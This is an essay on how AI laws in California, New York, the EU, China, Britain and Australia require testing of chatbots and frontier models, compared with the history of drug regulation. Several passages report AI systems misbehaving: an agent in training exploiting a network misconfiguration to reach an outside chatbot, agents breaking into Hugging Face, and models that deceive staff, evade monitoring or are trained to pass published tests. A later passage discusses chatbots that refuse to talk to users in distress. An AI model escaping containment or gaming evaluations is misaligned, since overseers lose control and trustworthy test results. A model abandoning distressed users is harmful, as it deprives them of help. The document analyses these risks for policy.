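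SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Developers write their own plans, and the law does not list required tests or set a score that would block a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including some models they have not released to consumers.

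A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
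- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A single suicide is far below the threshold. Several hundred suicides over a year would probably fall outside the definition too, because they would happen in separate conversations. A lawyer could argue that one faulty update was a single incident with many victims. But the deaths would still have to involve one of the listed kinds of conduct, and California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime from murder.

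SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury. This provision is more naturally read as covering a model that acts against its developer's control, and a chatbot that gives bad advice through the ordinary app fits that poorly. A family might still argue that OpenAI lost control of what ChatGPT told their son.

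New York's legislature originally passed a stricter RAISE Act, which set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A teenager's suicide would not meet the harm threshold in either version.

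Developers could include tests of suicidal conversations in their published frameworks. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, so such a voluntary promise might become enforceable, which gives companies a reason not to make it. A court would have to decide whether the duty extends to promises about harms that are not catastrophic.

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates both testing and training more closely. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and imposing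 fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation mainly covers strategic attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that feeds a user's delusion or flatters a lonely man until he distrusts his mother falls outside its main focus.

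The Code is still more relevant than SB 53. It highlights persuasion over many turns and personalised influence, so a good test for manipulation might reveal some of the behaviour the families describe. It also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent gives regulators a fair argument that ChatGPT's replies affect health on a large scale.

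The AI Act also counts an incident as serious if it leads directly or indirectly to a person's death, and developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Under the Code, a signatory should send its first report on a death within ten days of establishing or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. If Adam Raine had lived in Europe and used a covered model after these duties began, his parents' evidence might have led to a report to a regulator as well as a lawsuit.

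Developers must also document their training methods, their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for, and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. It could include reward signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which the families in San Francisco can seek only through discovery. The public mainly sees a summary of the content used for training.

A separate part of the AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to chatbots of any size but does not require a particular test. Fines can reach 7% of turnover.

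### China, Britain and Australia

China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive services in December 2025. They cover AI that imitates human personality and communication and interacts emotionally with users. Providers would have to conduct a security assessment when they launch such a service, when they change it significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and submit the results to the provincial authorities.

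If a user clearly threatened suicide, the draft would also require a person to take over the conversation and try to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers would have to clean and label training data, guard against tampering, use methods such as adversarial training, and check the safety of any synthetic data. Some of these rules would interest the American families, but the training data provisions also require the data to reflect "core socialist values", and a state that can inspect training data to protect children can also use that power to control a model's political output.

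Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and to repeat the assessment before any significant change to their design. It applies to chatbots that search the web, and to Character.AI because users can share the Characters they create. It might not cover a chatbot that only talks privately with one user. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so those duties would be relevant to conversations of the kind the Raines describe. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

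Australia's online safety codes have covered companion chatbots since March 2026. They are meant to keep sexual material and content that promotes self-harm away from minors, largely through risk assessments and age checks. Companies that break them face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes don't specify how companies must train their models.

### The testing duties compared

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | What the company must assess | Who assesses | Before release? | Training | Maximum penalty |
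|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Offering the chatbot | Nothing | Nobody | No | Not regulated | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| Adam's Law | Operators that admit minors | New or substantially modified chatbot | Listed harms to children | The operator; an auditor reviews | Yes, but audits can come later | Not regulated | $15,000 per affected child, per violation |
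| New York, 2025 | AI companion operators | Offering the companion | Nothing | Nobody | No | Not regulated | $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 | Providers of most chatbots | Minors, or users of unknown age | No set test; 12 banned categories | Left to the provider | No set test | Not regulated | $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | New or substantially modified frontier model | Catastrophic risks | The developer, under its own framework | Yes, or at release | Not regulated directly | $1 million per violation |
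| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New frontier model | Catastrophic risks | The developer, under its own framework | Yes, or at release | Not regulated directly | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Developers of systemic-risk models | Placing the model on the EU market | Systemic risks, including manipulation | The developer; the Commission can also test | Yes | Records of methods and aims | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
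| China, 2025 draft | Providers of human-like services | Launch, major change or growth | Security, crisis handling, data | The provider, for the authorities | Yes | Rules on training data | Suspension of the service |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services with shared content or search | Launch or significant change | Illegal content, harm to children | The provider | Before significant changes | Not regulated | £18 million or 10% of revenue |

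### One model released in three ways

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in September 2027. It offers the model as a companion app for teenagers, as a general assistant that teenagers can also use, and through a programming interface that lets other companies build products on it. The table shows how the laws and drafts described above would apply to this hypothetical company.

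| Law | Teen companion | General assistant | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophic-risk tests in the developer's framework | The same tests | The same tests |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk evaluations, including manipulation | The same evaluations | The same evaluations |
| Adam's Law | Assessment of harms to children | The same, if the assistant meets users' social needs | No assessment by the developer; the app maker must do one |
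| SB 243 and New York, 2025 | No test; crisis protocol | No test; protocol in California, disputed in New York | The app maker needs the protocol |
| New York, 2026 | No set test; banned features | The same | The ban applies to the app maker |
| China, 2025 draft | Security assessment | Only if it interacts emotionally with users | The app maker must do the assessment |
| UK Online Safety Act | Risk assessment, if users share characters | Risk assessment, if it searches the web | Depends on the app |

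The answer for the frontier laws is the same in all three columns because they regulate the model. A developer that has already tested the model for weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks can largely reuse that work. None of these US laws requires the developer to test how the general assistant responds to a suicidal 26-year-old.

Adam's Law requires the developer to assess both of its own apps for children before release. One assessment can cover comparable chatbots, but the two apps may behave very differently if the companion has a romantic persona and the assistant does not. The first audit is not due until January 2029, 16 months after release, unless a later modification increases the risk. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

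The interface leaves the largest gap. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue uses it to build a companion chatbot for 15-year-olds. The start-up is the operator under Adam's Law, so it has to assess harms to children, but it needs no audit before 2032. It can run test conversations, write a system prompt and add filters, but it probably cannot see what the developer rewarded in post-training, and it cannot retrain the original model if the tests go badly.

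Adam's Law gives the start-up no right to the developer's own test results on self-harm or emotional reliance. The start-up could ask for them in its contract, and a developer that wanted customers in the children's market might agree. The developer knows the most about the model, but the chatbot laws don't require it to test the model for this use. That duty falls on the start-up, which has to study the model from the outside unless the developer shares its results.

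## Whether rules made for chatbots reach frontier development

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT to children in California to assess the risks to those children before releasing a new version. Some advocates hope that duties like this will lead to rules on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Whether they will depends on how much a chatbot's release has to do with the rest of a frontier developer's work, and on whether legislators extend a rule after passing it.

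### The argument for reach

A frontier developer usually trains one model and offers it to teenagers, programmers and scientists. If the law requires a test before teenagers can use the model, the developer has to finish the test before releasing it to anyone. The law also creates auditors, test records and officials who know how to read them, and legislators can later ask those auditors and officials to look at other dangers.

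In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, compares a chatbot to a child's car seat, which has to be tested. He preferred the original AB 1064, which would have required developers to have their products audited for safety. He thinks that looking for harmful behaviour this way would help other people as well as children. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, points out that flattery and persuasion work on adults too.

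Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would instead start with federal transparency and audit rules that cover frontier developers' safety practices in general, including those that address risks to children. He worries that separate laws for each risk will form a patchwork.

In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht agrees that the deaths are an opportunity to write broader rules, but he expects companies and politicians to settle for age gates and teen modes. He argues that teenagers will get around these, that developers can then blame the child or the parents, and that political pressure for a law on frontier models will meanwhile fade. The demands of some child-safety groups fit his worry. Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a coalition of children's, family and consumer groups proposed that minors should not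 use humanlike companions at all, a rule a company could follow by checking ages, without testing a model.

People worried about catastrophic risk also disagree about whether to seek a mass following. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a coalition built around more familiar concerns, because protests about future superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks a popular movement would probably do more harm than good, partly because the public would associate serious organisations with protesters it considers cranks.

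### What a release duty would delay

OpenAI has so far built its safety training for teenagers into the post-training of its general models, which supports the idea that a test for teenagers affects all users. But the company could train a separate model for teenagers. If that model failed a test on self-harm, OpenAI could retrain it without changing the model that scientists and programmers use.

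Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March, and its staff start using it the same day. On 1 April the company sells it to other businesses through a programming interface and opens it to adults who have proved their age. Teenagers keep the previous model until 15 May, when the company completes its risk assessment. The law has delayed only the teenagers' version, by about six weeks. Adam's Law would probably allow this, because a company that keeps minors out of a chatbot does not have to assess it.

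But a company that runs two models has to maintain both, and adults who don't want to prove their age get the older one. If the assessment takes a week, the company will probably wait and release the new model to everyone at once. A light duty is therefore likely to affect the whole release, but only slightly. A more demanding duty, such as a six-month assessment, gives the company a much stronger reason to keep teenagers on a separate model.

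Developers sometimes delay a whole model over safety. OpenAI has postponed some releases, GPT-6.1 Astra's among them, because it needed longer to bring the models up to its own standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A chatbot law would similarly delay a model only if the developer could not avoid the law by changing who gets the model first.

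### What tests for catastrophic capabilities measure

Tests of how a model handles suicidal conversations measure what it usually does, while tests for catastrophic capabilities measure what it could do for someone determined to misuse it, or on its own if it escaped control. Testers therefore give the model tools and several attempts, and they may remove its safeguards. Small chances add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the turns of a long conversation. If a model finds a working attack on 2% of independent attempts, a hacker who can try 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, even though that 2% average would make the model look harmless.

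OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, sorts the results into tiers. In the lowest tier for hacking, a model gives about as much help as people can already find publicly. In the middle tier, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and in the highest, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, the middle tier begins when a model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training, and the top tier includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. The tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people and evade monitoring.

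The results determine which safeguards a model needs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

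A model can do well on tests of crisis conversations and badly on tests for catastrophic risks, or the reverse. A gentle, careful chatbot may also be able to explain how to make a pathogen, and a small companion model that encourages suicide may be useless to a hacker. Training a model to respond more kindly to people in distress does not remove what it has learned about biology. A law that required better tests of crisis conversations would therefore produce no direct evidence about most catastrophic risks.

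The two kinds of testing overlap most on manipulation. OpenAI's framework lists manipulation as a systemic risk, mainly in the form of influence operations and election interference. The company says it is at an early stage of assessing this risk, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Researchers studying delusions need to measure how far a chatbot shifts someone's beliefs over hundreds of turns, and a test for this could also show how persuasive the model would be in a political campaign. Both fields also need to know whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because a good score would then be poor evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

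### One process for both kinds of test

A combined process would begin when the developer froze a version of the model and recorded its weights, system prompt and safeguards, so that everyone tested the same thing. Before staff could use it widely, security specialists would measure its dangerous capabilities and check that the developer could contain it. Before the public could use it, clinicians would run long simulated conversations with the safeguards on and then off. The results would go into one file, and one official could delay the release. After release, the developer would report deaths and security breaches through the same channel, and a major change to the model would start the process again.

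Testing chatbots for harm to children and testing frontier models for weapons risks would require very different experts. A coalition on children's safety wants regular outside audits with child-development experts, according to The Daily Signal's *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*. Child-development experts could not judge a plan for a virus, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. But all the testers need access to the same model, reliable records of what changed, and someone with the authority to act on their findings. The state would have to create these only once.

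Adam's Law provides only a small part of this, because its auditors do not have to test the model and legislators would have to pass a new law for them to audit other hazards. Extending a frontier law to cover crisis conversations, as Brundage's approach suggests, might be easier than extending a chatbot law to cover weapons. A frontier law already applies to the company that trained the model, while a chatbot law may apply to a start-up that cannot inspect the model.

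### Models that no customer uses

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and never release some models at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from public use. Staff may work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model edit code or start training runs. Customers and journalists cannot see this use, so regulators learn only what the company tells them.

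A chatbot law generally takes effect when a company offers a product to the public, so training and testing a model internally does not trigger it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule requiring tests of crisis conversations before release would not have applied to that model.

Frontier laws cover more of this, but they have gaps. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines key terms such as "extensively" or gives anyone a way to verify the summaries independently. The federal Risk Evaluation Act is still a bill, and its enforcement would begin only when a company released a model externally. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether Europe's law applies to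 internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is a little more optimistic about existing law in general, because some legal definitions of deployment include a company's own use of a system.

Chatbot rules also don't cover developers with no consumer product. They could sell models only to governments and banks, or keep them for their own research, and owe no duty to teenagers because they have no teenage customers. OpenAI is unlikely to give up ChatGPT to avoid a risk assessment, but a new company might reasonably prefer a market that doesn't require one.

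A release rule can still reveal some information about earlier stages. OpenAI says it examines alerts from internal use before it releases a model. An auditor reviewing why the company considered a chatbot safe could ask for those alerts, and might learn that the model had deceived staff or ignored instructions. But the auditor would learn this months after the internal use began, and would have had no power to stop it.

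### What OpenAI now does voluntarily

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains why the safeguards differ. OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to make a research model safe, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. When employees use the model, it has access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so isolation offers much less protection. For public release, OpenAI adds more safety tests, outside testing of its most capable models and investigations of misuse.

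In one incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

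OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. The format suits hazards from both training and chatbots. In a safety case for training, OpenAI might claim that a model cannot reach the internet, describe each barrier and give the results of attempts to break through. In one for a chatbot, it could claim that the model almost never encourages suicide in long conversations, and cite simulations and live data. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation.

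These reviews cover the stages that chatbot laws miss, and legislators could copy them. But OpenAI tightened them because of the Hugging Face incident, and there is no sign that the suicides prompted them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public bodies that can evaluate models before release, and it also bases its case on security incidents.

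The practice remains voluntary, and OpenAI judges itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November OpenAI also let in staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A legal mandate could set those standards and prevent a company from withdrawing access after a bad report.

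### Two drug disasters and the laws that followed

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The company sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update had a similar weakness to Massengill's checks, since it measured whether users liked the new version.

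Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label was false. The name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. State attorneys general are in a comparable position when they use OpenAI's statements about safety to challenge its testing.

A stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known. The law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how the law changed the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new ones.

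The next expansion better supports the argument for reach. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on drug prices and marketing in 1959. Doctors abroad then discovered that thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with these defects. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug because there was too little evidence that it was safe, and the United States had 17 such births.

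Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive his bill, and both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October. It required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the new requirement went well beyond the harm that had made the law possible. The amendments also regulated an earlier stage of development. While its application was pending, the American company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in trials, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. From 1963, companies had to give the FDA a detailed plan for each trial before starting it.

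Drug regulation spread from sale to development, as some people hope AI regulation will, but only after 24 years, a second disaster and another act of Congress. Drug trials also involved patients outside the company, whose injuries could be counted, while a model that writes code for its developer's own researchers has no equivalent outside group.

### Why social media went differently

Congress has also held years of hearings about social media and children. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified about the company's research on teenagers in October 2021. Five chief executives testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2024, and that July the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass a package containing the Kids Online Safety Act. The House did not vote on it, and after the parents' hearing in 2025, IAPP still listed it as a measure Congress was exploring. No federal law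 requires a social-media company to test a feature's effects on children before releasing it.

| | Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of cause | A laboratory found the poison | A distinctive pattern of birth defects | Disputed | Disputed in most cases |
| A test that could have caught it | Simple animal tests | Studies of use in pregnancy | None widely accepted | Long simulated conversations, in part |
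| Federal agency reviewing the product | FDA, with weak powers | FDA, already reviewing safety | None | None |
| A bill already before Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since autumn 2025 |
| A free-speech defence | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| From public alarm to federal law | About 8 months | About 3 months | No testing law after years of hearings | No law after 15 months |

Deaths and a pending bill were not enough to make Congress act. Dinitrophenol, a diet drug, had killed and blinded people before 1937 without prompting legislation. The campaign to regulate social media had sympathetic families, senators from both parties and a finished bill, but it lacked an agreed cause of the harm and a test that a company could pass or fail. Social media companies could also argue that a rule about their product was a rule about speech.

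Chatbot deaths fall between the drug cases and social media in how clearly the evidence ties the product to the harm. A chat log is better evidence than a teenager's viewing history because it records what the product wrote to the person who died, but it does not establish what caused the death as chemical analysis did in the drug cases. The Hugging Face incident is closer to the drug cases in some respects, because the agents' break-in is undisputed and a company can test its barriers. But it had no victims whose parents could testify. That may be why advocates for each cause want something from the other. The comparison relies on only two disasters, both chosen because they led to laws, so it can suggest which conditions matter but cannot show how often they lead to legislation.

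### What a testing mandate would cost

After the 1962 amendments, the FDA's approvals of new single drugs fell by about two-thirds, from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 a year over the following decade. Critics said the law kept useful treatments from patients and made drugs more expensive. Some of the missing drugs probably did not work, and the law was meant to stop those, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how many there were. Still, legislators should expect a serious testing duty to delay some good models along with the bad ones.

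A legal deadline for self-harm testing could lead a company to take people and computing power away from voluntary work on weapons risks or loss of control. Some of this competition is avoidable, because a clinician who rates crisis conversations would not otherwise study pathogens. But the same engineers may build both kinds of test, and the same executives may read the results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. That is reassuring about public attention, but it isn't evidence about how companies assign staff. Requiring both kinds of test by law would at least prevent companies from always neglecting one for the other.

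Leicht warns against shallow measures that developers can train their models to pass. A model might learn to give a crisis number whenever it recognises a standard test conversation, but handle real conversations no better than before. An independent tester can check for this by keeping some test conversations secret. Suppose a new model scores 96% on the published conversations and 78% on the secret ones, while older models score about the same on both. Then the developer has probably trained the new model for the published set. The tester has to write new conversations regularly, because each secret set becomes less secret with use. Leicht doubts there are yet enough good evaluators to do such work quickly and thoroughly if the law required it.

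Mandatory assessments could protect OpenAI from new competitors, because small companies would spend a larger share of their revenue on them. A $2 million assessment would cost 10% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million, but 0.02% for a company that takes in $10 billion. California responded by exempting smaller companies from the audit until 2032, but a small company's chatbot can harm a teenager as badly as a large one's. Leicht also fears that strict rules for the big chatbots would send teenagers to cruder ones. It might be better for the developer of the underlying model to test it once and share the results with every company that builds on it, so that a start-up would only have to test what it had changed.

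If a company is liable for harmful replies but not for unhelpful ones, its safest choice is to end any conversation that mentions suicide, which would leave people in distress with less help. Suppose that talking to ChatGPT makes things better for 5% of the roughly one million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and worse for 1%. (Nobody knows the real percentages.) Refusing to talk to any of them would prevent harm to 10,000 people a week but deprive 50,000 of help. A chatbot that refused would get a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful replies, so a regulator would also have to count abandoning the user as a failure.
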